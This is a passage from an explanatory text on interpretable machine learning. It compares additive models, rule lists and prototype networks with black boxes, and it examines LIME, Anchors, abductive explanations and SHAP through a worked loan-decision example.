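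f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

Most terms depend on one feature, so a reader can plot each as a curve and see, for example, at what age a risk starts to rise. A term that depends on two features can be plotted as a heatmap. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version, builds its curves from many small trees.

The loan formula is an additive model with one pair term. Income and savings together contribute 0 if the applicant has neither, 0.1 for savings alone, 0.3 for a high income alone and 0.7 for both. Debt contributes −0.2, and every applicant starts from 0.2. Without the pair term, the closest additive formula across the eight rows (by squared error) is 0.125 + 0.45I + 0.25S − 0.2D. It is off by 0.075 in every row, though all eight decisions stay the same. The loss of accuracy can be much larger on other data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*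 (2026) notes that additive models give up accuracy for readability on datasets dominated by interactions among many features, but remain competitive on tabular data.

The individual terms can be complex functions. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) uses a separate small neural network for each feature and each chosen pair of features. An actuary can't interpret the weights in these networks, but each network has only one or two inputs, so a plot can show everything it does. The model also includes constraints that pricing needs, such as smooth curves and premiums that never fall as certain risks increase.

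The best-known example of why it helps to read a model comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In a 2015 paper, Rich Caruana and colleagues report that a rule-learning program produced the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

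Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The researchers chose not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the asthma pattern and others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma effect again in an additive model, where it was a separate term that a doctor could inspect and remove. Doctors recognised this error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. When inspecting the same model, they could easily have missed a false pattern that agreed with their expectations.

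### Image models that compare parts with examples

Sparsity makes little sense for images, since a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin describes networks that instead learn prototypes, which are parts of training images typical of a class, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. In her example, a bird's head, throat and feathers each match a prototype from a clay-coloured sparrow.

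A reader can see which parts the network compared and how much each match counted. The network uses these matches to make its prediction, so they are not a post hoc explanation. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a reader who sees that two throats "match" doesn't know whether the network responded to colour, texture or the lighting in the photograph.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

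Rudin begins her case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions by arguing that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. The explanation would itself be a readable model with the same outputs. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs, and users generally don't know which ones.

This argument is sound for explanations that are themselves models, which is how she uses the word. It doesn't apply to narrower statements. "You would have been approved without the debt" is exactly true of the refused applicant, and the lender can confirm it by rerunning the application without the debt. The statement can be exact because it covers only one applicant and one change, which is also why it couldn't replace the lender's model.

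Her next premise is that fidelity differs from faithfulness. Suppose the past applicants with savings were exactly those who owned a home. A rule that used "owns a home" in place of "has savings" would match every past decision, even though the lender never asks about homes, but it would fail for the first tenant with savings.

Rudin's real-world example is the ProPublica model of COMPAS that included race. That model was linear, but COMPAS seems not to be. A linear model cannot fit a curved effect of age, and if race is correlated with age, the race term can pick up part of the age effect that the age term misses. A race effect in ProPublica's model is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS uses race. COMPAS could still be unfair, because a score based only on age and criminal record can burden one group more than another.

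The argument for interpretable models would be much weaker if black boxes were far more accurate. Rudin says that for structured data with meaningful features, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well. Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On the Broward County data, the three-rule CORELS list had rates of true and false positives and negatives similar to those of COMPAS.

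The short list is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time and errors are independent, about 73% of 130-factor surveys will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a list that uses only age, sex and prior offences.

The comparison has limited relevance to neural networks because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result therefore shows that a secret score gives a court no extra accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a complicated one would. Rudin addresses that question by citing other studies of reoffending, in which interpretable machine-learning tools were about as accurate as standard ones. She also cites a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO. The organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, but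 interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

Rudin proposes two rules for regulators. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to defend because it doesn't require assuming that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes.

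### Replies to the argument

The claim that explanations "must be wrong" doesn't settle whether to use them, because approximations can still be useful. Engineers design bridges with Newton's mechanics, which is wrong in principle, but they know where it fails and by roughly how much. An explanation of a black box deserves similar trust only if someone has measured its fidelity in the region where people will use it.

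Another reply applies Rudin's demand for faithfulness to interpretable models themselves. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg, who call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". The standard example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Many researchers took large weights to mark the words behind a prediction, but studies that checked this reached contradictory conclusions. Madsen and colleagues add that often only part of a so-called white-box model is transparent. For instance, some question-answering networks write out a readable series of steps and then follow it, but how they arrive at the steps is not necessarily readable.

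This reply is weak against the CORELS list, because the text of the list is the whole model. It is stronger against prototype networks, whose similarity scores come from a deep network.

Madsen and colleagues add a practical objection, that building interpretable models is difficult, specific to each task and rare in industry, whereas a post hoc method does not affect the model's performance and can be applied after something has gone wrong. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take effort to build, but replies that in high-stakes settings an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

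### Many models fit the same data

Rudin's general reason to expect accurate simple models starts from model multiplicity, the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. In the loan table, for example, three one-rule lists tie for the lowest objective value at λ = 0.2. Each approves some applicants, denies the rest, and agrees with the lender in seven of the eight rows.

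| List | Kind of applicant it gets wrong | Result for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if high income | High income, no savings, debt | Approved |
| Approve if high income and savings | High income, no savings, no debt | Denied for lack of savings |
| Approve if high income and no debt | High income, savings, debt | Denied because of the debt |

The three lists are equally accurate and short but use different features. The refused applicant would get a loan under one of them and be refused under the other two for different reasons.

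Rudin uses the term *Rashomon set* for the models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. Finite data cannot identify a single best model. A test on 1,000 cases, for example, measures an accuracy of 85% only to within about two percentage points, so models within that range are hard to tell apart. She argues that if the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably contains some functions that simpler ones can approximate well, in which case the simpler ones also belong to the set. As evidence that such sets are often large, she notes that algorithms as different as random forests and neural networks frequently perform similarly on the same dataset.

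As Rudin says, this argument is about likelihood. It does not guarantee that a given dataset has an accurate simple model, and even where one exists, finding it may be computationally hard. The argument is also weaker for large datasets, because more data can rule out models that are consistent with a small sample.

Multiplicity lets experts choose the version that makes most sense to them, but it also limits what they can learn from reading one. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared algorithms for training additive models and found that equally accurate ones can learn different or even contradictory patterns. Models that used very few features sometimes missed patterns and were unfair to rare groups. A clinician who reads one additive model learns exactly how that model works, but another, equally accurate one might show a different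 curve for the same symptom. (For a rejected applicant, multiplicity also means that a change which satisfies one model may not satisfy its replacement.)

### Accuracy on tables of data

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran what they believe is the largest comparison of interpretable models so far. They used 216 real-world datasets, 137 for predicting a quantity (regression) and 79 for predicting one of two classes (classification). They count sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four are in both groups, which leaves twelve kinds of model. They trained and tested each model on four splits of every dataset, tuning its settings separately each time. They limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six to keep them readable.

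In regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came second with scores that did not differ significantly from the EBMs'. Plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The other models' scores overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable order among them. An algorithm for provably optimal trees produced much smaller trees than the standard method at slightly lower accuracy, but took about a hundred times longer to train.

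This comparison included only interpretable methods, so it shows which one to try first but not how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though it concentrated on additive models.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) directly compares many methods on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for two interpretable models and two black boxes. CatBoost adds up the outputs of many trees. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a network trained on huge numbers of artificial tables that can predict on a new table without further training by taking its labelled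 rows as input.

| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The EBM is within two points of CatBoost everywhere and marginally ahead on BeyondArena. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The gap is largest on TALENT, where the EBM makes 22.1 errors per hundred cases and TabICLv2 makes 17.0, a difference of 30%. Logistic regression is four to eight points behind the EBM, so accuracy here depends more on which interpretable model someone picks than on whether they pick an interpretable model.

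The gap is wider for quantities. On 119 regression datasets, the EBM's typical error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's.

Additive models also compare less well on larger training sets. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets by hand for *TabArena*, a continuously updated leaderboard, and kept 51, with up to 250,000 training rows each. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) printed a version of it at the end of October 2026, in which the best EBM entry has 1,254 points and is 58th of 99. The best CatBoost entry has 1,400, the best linear model 988 and the leader, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, 1,957. By these ratings, the EBM should lose to CatBoost on about 70% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%.

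Elo counts wins but not their margins, so a model that always loses narrowly gets a very low rating. The EBM entries slightly overstate how well a readable model performs, because Erickson and colleagues' procedure combines several trained copies of a model, and several sets of curves are harder to read than one.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares XGBoost, another model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, with logistic regression and a single decision tree on seven datasets. XGBoost beats the better of those two by 1.5 to 19 points of F1, depending on the dataset. F1 is a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

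Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate therefore holds only in some cases. It still holds fairly well for classification when a good additive model is compared with a sum of trees, which was among the strongest options when she wrote. Newer tabular foundation models are consistently more accurate than interpretable ones. Rudin would object that benchmarks hold the data fixed, whereas analysts who can read a model notice faults in the data and fix them. In her project on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results and reprocessing the data helped far more. This is an advantage of readable models, but an analyst could also use one to clean the data and then train a black box on the cleaned data.

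Because the gap in accuracy varies so much, it makes sense to measure it for each task. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving to additive ones and then carefully checking what a more complex model adds.

Some researchers try to close the gap by making foundation models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version of one such model that shows explicit weights on the training examples with each prediction. This version averaged 82.9% on 55 datasets, compared with 83.3% for the original. Eisenberg and colleagues use TabICLv2 to find past cases similar to the new one, then fit a linear formula that makes the prediction. Their method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on the four collections above.

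The formula shows exactly how the score is calculated, but not how the network chose the similar cases. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction through that choice. A lender could tell an applicant that debt had no effect on the score, even though debt had determined which past applicants the lender compared them with. Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for verification applies fully here, because much of the regained accuracy depends on the network, which nobody can read.

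### Images, text and language models

There is less evidence for non-tabular data. Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the image networks they were built from. This suggests that making the final step readable need not reduce accuracy much, but most of the network remains as opaque as before.

Madsen and colleagues note that researchers working with text have moved towards larger models because these generally perform better on test data. A linear model that counts words can sort newsgroup posts by topic, and a person can read its weights. But no point score, rule list or additive model can hold a conversation or write a working program, so on these tasks no interpretable model's accuracy can be compared with a language model's. People who want to know why a language model gave an answer therefore have to explain a black box.

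## LIME and other local surrogate models

One way to explain a single prediction of a black-box model is to alter the input in many small ways, record how the output changes, and fit a simple model to the results. This local surrogate only has to approximate the black box near one case, so it can be far simpler. The best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2016.

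### The procedure

LIME is model-agnostic and has six steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of items a person can recognise. For a text, these are its words. For a photograph, they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each item has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, whatever features the model itself uses.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching random items to 0, which deletes words or greys out patches.
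3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original. The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose the K items that best account for the outputs, where K is small enough for a person to read.
6. Fit a linear model to the outputs using those K items, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more. Its coefficients are the explanation.

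Formally, if f is the black box, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ exp(−d²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum over the altered copies is the local loss, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the sum, z is a copy in the form the black box accepts, and z′ is the same copy as a list of ones and zeros. For linear surrogates, the penalty is zero for up to K nonzero coefficients and infinite for more. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so LIME picks the K items with the lasso, a regression method that shrinks many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

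Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The readable items may be unable to express what the model does. For example, no list of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model may also be too nonlinear near the input for any linear surrogate to fit it. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

### LIME on the refused application

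The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so LIME can use all of them and needs no random sampling. LIME codes each feature as 1 if it matches the refused applicant's value (high income, no savings, debt) and 0 if it differs. The squared distance d² is then the number of features that differ.

| Changes from the applicant | Score | Weight at σ = 0.5 | Weight at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
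| Low income | 0.0 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Savings | 0.7 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| No debt | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Low income, savings | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |
| Low income, no debt | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |
| Savings, no debt | 0.9 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |
| All three | 0.3 | 0.000006 | 0.47 |

Fitting a linear model with all three features gives these coefficients:

| Applicant's feature | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
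| High income | +0.31 | +0.43 |
| No savings | −0.39 | −0.27 |
| Debt | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The most important feature is the lack of savings at one width and the high income at the other, although nothing is random.

The reason is the interaction between income and savings. Each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by exp(−1/σ²), so the weighting has the same effect as keeping each feature independently with probability

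p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) proves this equivalence for LIME in general. When features vary independently, a least-squares coefficient is the average effect of switching that feature from 0 to 1. For income, that effect is 0.3 without savings and 0.6 with them. Copies without savings carry a share p of the weight, so the income coefficient is 0.6 − 0.3p. By the same reasoning, the coefficient for no savings is −0.1 − 0.3p. The share p falls from 0.98 at σ = 0.5 to 0.56 at σ = 2. The debt coefficient is −0.2 at every width.

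The coefficients of the two leading features are equal in size at p = 5/6, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.79. As σ shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, the effects of changing one feature of this applicant at a time. As σ grows, the kernel widens and the explanation becomes global, with coefficients approaching 0.45, −0.25 and −0.2, those of the best additive approximation to the whole model.

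Both explanations are correct for their own weighting, but they are not equally useful to the applicant. With K = 1, the explanation from the wide kernel would include only the high income, which counted in the applicant's favour. The quality of the fit isn't enough to detect this problem, because the surrogate's weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that it reproduces, is high for both kernels (0.99 at σ = 0.5 and 0.93 at σ = 2).

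### The first fidelity test

Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME against a known answer by using two interpretable classifiers, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree. They trained both to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, using at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations, also ten words long, recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers had used. A simpler method, which repeatedly deletes the most influential word, did much worse on the decision tree, where removing one word often has no effect.

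This was good early evidence that LIME can find the right features, but recall measures only whether a feature appears in the explanation. In the loan case, any explanation with three features would have perfect recall, even if its coefficients had the wrong signs. The test also used small models and 15,000 altered copies per explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues then ran experiments in which people used the explanations to choose between classifiers and to improve one.

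### Disagreement between runs

Later measurements contradict Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that distance weights make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". The weights in fact contribute to its sensitivity to this noise.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case and returned five features, but only three features appeared in every run. They also tested LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours, 600 inputs in all. They compared runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of five with two features in common score 0.25. For two patients and lists of one to five features, the average index was between 0.17 and 0.37.

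The results for images are similar. Tan and colleagues explain why with the example of a photograph divided into 20 patches and LIME's default width for images, 0.25. Hiding one patch cuts a copy's weight to about a ten-millionth, and hiding ten cuts it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Random copies typically hide about half the patches, and only about two in 100,000 hide one or none, so almost all the copies have almost no effect on the fit. LIME's software also penalises large coefficients, and this penalty then dominates the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the top 20 patches from different runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4.

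The number of copies also affects the explanation. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports that changing the number from the default 5,000 to other values between 1,000 and 7,000 reduced the similarity of text explanations by 16% to 28.5% on average. The effect was larger for longer documents. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed or sampling deterministically. A fixed seed makes an explanation repeatable, but an analyst who uses a different seed could still get a different explanation.

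### The size of the neighbourhood

Exact computation removes sampling noise but not the dependence on the neighbourhood. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated data in which three features sorted cases into six groups. Three features determined the label within each group, but they were not the same three in every group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. LIME tended to return the sorting features, even in groups where others determined the label. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth for one of those groups, LIME found the features that determined the label. The forest had evidently learned the true pattern in that group, though it may not have done so everywhere.

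Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that LIME can give weight to locally irrelevant features even when the features are independent and there is no estimation error. Their example is a model that uses one pair of features when a switch feature is negative and another pair when it is positive.

The loan decisions have the same structure, with income as the switch. An applicant with a low income, no savings and a debt would be refused even with savings. But if LIME explains the decision (1 for approve, 0 for deny) at σ = 2, it gives having no savings a coefficient of about −0.25, because many of the weighted copies have a high income. At σ = 0.5 the coefficient is only about −0.02.

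The drawback of using a narrow kernel as a remedy is that it leaves most randomly drawn copies with no weight. Amoukou and Brunel add that an earlier theoretical study by Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing a single setting can make an important feature's coefficient vanish.

### Unrealistic copies and image segments

LIME changes features independently, so some of the altered copies describe people who could hardly exist. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, gives the example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The model's outputs for such people influence the explanation, even though nobody will ever need those outputs. A dishonest developer can also hide a model's bias from LIME by making the model give unbiased outputs on inputs that look artificial.

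For images, the explanation also depends on how the software divides the picture. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) explained a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. They measured how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of regions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.43 with Quickshift and 0.79 with SLIC, both standard methods for making superpixels. It was 0.93 with boxes around the text and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid. Part of the difference comes from the number of regions, since combining the text boxes with a fine grid lowered agreement to 0.62.

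High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because a large grid square may combine important and unimportant content. A better test is whether the explanation exposes a known fault. Many pages in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies had shown that networks rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. The comparison favours text boxes, since Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages by that method's success. Still, an analyst using SLIC would probably have missed the fault on most of them.

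### Sorting numbers into bins

By default, LIME's software sorts the values of each numerical feature into four bins, so an explanation that appears to be about age is about an age band. *Explainability Fact Sheets* notes that the software also draws random values from within the bins, which adds another source of noise.

Patel tested how much binning matters for LIME and for SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The model was a random forest that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Patel kept the forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, then explained the predictions for the same 120 people. Patel also turned off LIME's own binning. The table shows the typical change in the age attribution, divided by the change from rerunning the same method with a new seed.

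| Age bands | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 of equal population | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5 of equal population | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 of equal population | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Binning had a larger effect than rerunning in all six versions for SHAP, but only with three bands for LIME. The order of the features hardly changed for either method, and the top three typically stayed the same. Readers who only want a shortlist would therefore notice no difference, but the sizes of the attributions could lead them to a different conclusion about age.

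These results don't show that LIME is more reliable than SHAP. LIME's rerun noise was about five times SHAP's, measured as a share of each explanation's total, and fitting a straight line across several age bands may smooth out real steps. Some of SHAP's response is also appropriate, because the forest received different ages. With three bands of equal width, it received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. Yet the forest's yes/no prediction changed for at most 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% had a large change in SHAP's age attribution without a change in prediction.

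LIME's median R² stayed at about 0.54, so the usual measure of fit did not reveal the problem. It rose to 0.62 when Patel switched LIME's own binning back on. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one model, so the exact ratios probably won't carry over to others.

### Attempts to repair LIME

DLIME, a deterministic variant, removes the randomness by grouping the training data into clusters and fitting the surrogate to real cases near the input, so the same input always gets the same explanation. However, *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate may approximate the model badly where there are few training cases. DLIME also requires the training data, which a rejected applicant or outside auditor may not have.

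S-LIME still uses random copies but adjusts how many it draws. Each time it adds a feature to the explanation, it tests whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a repeated run, and draws more copies if not. On the sepsis network, this raised the Jaccard index to between 0.78 and 1, with up to 100,000 copies. It can't resolve a true tie, such as the one between income and savings at σ ≈ 0.79, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum number of copies. The user still has to choose the kernel width.

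GLIME builds the distance weights into the sampling. One version keeps each patch with the probability p from the loan calculation, so every copy counts equally. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations with only 200 to 400 copies at the default width, σ = 0.25. But by the formula for p, each patch would be hidden only about once in nine million draws at that width, so nearly all of those copies should be the unaltered photograph. Explanations from different runs could then agree without containing any information about the model. Another version avoids this problem by adding random noise to the image instead of hiding patches, but it measures the model's response to noise, not to the absence of an object.

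Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, focus on the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. They add slight noise to the input to make nearby points. From each point, they search for a minimal change that flips the model's answer, then for another that flips it back. They fit a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the boundary. They tested the method on 18 neural networks with tabular data. The best version had an average R² of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for both LIME and GLIME.

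That gap probably overstates the improvement. Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and a linear model fits a small neighbourhood more easily. LIME also beat every version of ABLE on one of the networks. Stability under slight changes to the input improved less, from an average Jaccard index of 0.88 for LIME to 0.90–0.93 for the versions of ABLE. Three of the four versions need the model's gradients, which an outsider rarely has. The fourth needs only the model's outputs and had an average R² of 0.83.

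OptiLIME is a method for choosing the kernel width by balancing stability against fit. No such procedure can determine whether the applicant wants to know about small changes to their own case or about how the lender treats applicants generally.

### Anchors

The applicant can't tell from a LIME coefficient which other cases it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, proposed *anchors* to address this. An anchor is a rule, such as "no savings and a debt", that is true of the case and is nearly always enough to produce the same decision.

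*MAnchors* (2025) formally defines an anchor as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a required precision, usually 95%. A rule's precision is how often altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule get the same output as the original. Its coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. Precision is estimated from samples, so the definition requires the rule to meet the threshold with high probability.

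For the refused applicant, with the eight rows counted equally, the candidates are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 62.5% | 100% |
| High income | 25% | 50% |
| No savings | 75% | 50% |
| Debt | 75% | 50% |
| High income and no savings | 50% | 25% |
| High income and debt | 50% | 25% |
| No savings and debt | 100% | 25% |

At a threshold of 95%, the anchor is "no savings and debt". Income isn't needed, although it had the largest LIME coefficient at σ = 2.

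Real models have too many possible rules to list, so the first version of Anchors, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), adds one condition at a time and samples until one candidate is clearly the most precise. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the current software looks for the shortest sufficiently precise rule, because coverage takes a lot of computation to measure and shorter rules tend to apply more widely. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) notes that LIME removes every occurrence of a word from a text, while Anchors treats each occurrence separately.

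Precision depends on which inputs the software samples. Suppose only a tenth of the sampled applicants have high incomes, while savings and debt remain evenly split and independent. "No savings" then has a precision of 95%, because the only exceptions are high earners without debts, so it would qualify as an anchor at the usual threshold. But the refused applicant is a high earner, who could get the loan without any savings by clearing the debt.

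### Feature values that guarantee a decision

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines an *abductive explanation* as a set of the case's feature values that always, rather than nearly always, gives the model's output, whatever the other features are. No value can be removed from the set without losing this guarantee. For the refused applicant, the only such set is "no savings and debt". Explaining the exact score of 0.3, however, requires all three features, because a low income would reduce the score to 0.

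A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they were free to vary. The applicant has two, savings alone and debt alone. Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other, because each abductive explanation is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The applicant's abductive explanation therefore contains both savings and debt.

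The guarantee held when *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared Anchors with PyXAI, a tool that uses logic to compute explanations. Anchors always exceeded its 95% precision threshold, and PyXAI's sufficient explanations almost always had a precision of 100%. But the guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, so an explanation may contain conditions that no real case requires.

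Fast algorithms for finding abductive explanations exist for several families of classifiers, but for others finding even one is computationally hard. Létoffé and colleagues therefore describe a version that checks only a sample of inputs, which they present as a rigorous alternative to Anchors. This version is fast and needs only the model's outputs, but its guarantee applies only to the sample. If the lender's sample left out all high earners with no savings and no debt, the method would wrongly report that having no savings guarantees a refusal.

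## Shapley values and SHAP

The leading feature in a LIME explanation of the refused application depends on the kernel width, which the user chooses. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced that choice with a rule from game theory. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), gives each feature a share of the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and the shares add up exactly to that difference. The rule has no settings, but someone must still decide what counts as the model's prediction when some feature values are missing. Most disputes about SHAP are about that decision.

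### Dividing a joint gain

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule divides a group's joint earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose Ann alone would make €100 a day, Ben alone €50, and the two together €250. If Ann arrives first, she adds €100 and Ben adds €150. If Ben arrives first, he adds €50 and Ann adds €200. Shapley's rule averages each person's contribution over the two orders, so Ann gets €150 and Ben €100.

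In general there are d players. A coalition C is any subset of them, and v(C) is what that coalition earns. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (d − |C| − 1)! / d!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum covers every coalition that does not include i. The second bracket is the amount i adds by joining C. The first is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

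This is the only way of dividing the gain that has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are merged by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

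Lundberg and Lee prove a similar result for explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up. They require the total to match the model's output (local accuracy) and absent features to get zero (missingness). They also require that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its attribution must not fall (consistency). Only Shapley values meet all three conditions, so LIME, with its hand-picked weights, must violate local accuracy or consistency. The proof assumes that v has already been chosen, and the conditions do not help with that choice.

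### Features as players

SHAP applies Shapley values to a prediction by treating the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Most models can't run with missing features, so SHAP needs a value function, which defines what the model predicts when only some features are known. One such function keeps the explained case's values for the known features, fills in the rest from a reference population, and averages the outputs.

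For the refused applicant, who has a high income, no savings and a debt, suppose the reference population contains all eight types of applicant in equal numbers. The value function is then:

| Known features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| High income | 0.6 |
| No savings | 0.25 |
| Debt | 0.275 |
| High income, no savings | 0.4 |
| High income, debt | 0.5 |
| No savings, debt | 0.15 |
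| All three | 0.3 |

The six possible orders give income only two different contributions. It adds 0.225 in the three orders where it comes before savings and 0.15 in the three where it comes after, which averages to 0.1875. The lack of savings contributes −0.125 when it comes before income and −0.2 when it comes after, an average of −0.1625. Debt contributes −0.1 in every order. The explanation is therefore

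0.375 + 0.1875 (high income) − 0.1625 (no savings) − 0.1 (debt) = 0.3

A feature's SHAP value differs from the effect of changing that feature. Gaining savings would raise the applicant's score by 0.4, but the SHAP value for savings is only 0.1625 in size. It is smaller mainly because half the reference population also has no savings, so the applicant loses nothing on savings compared with them. Similarly, clearing the debt would add 0.2, twice the size of the SHAP value for debt.

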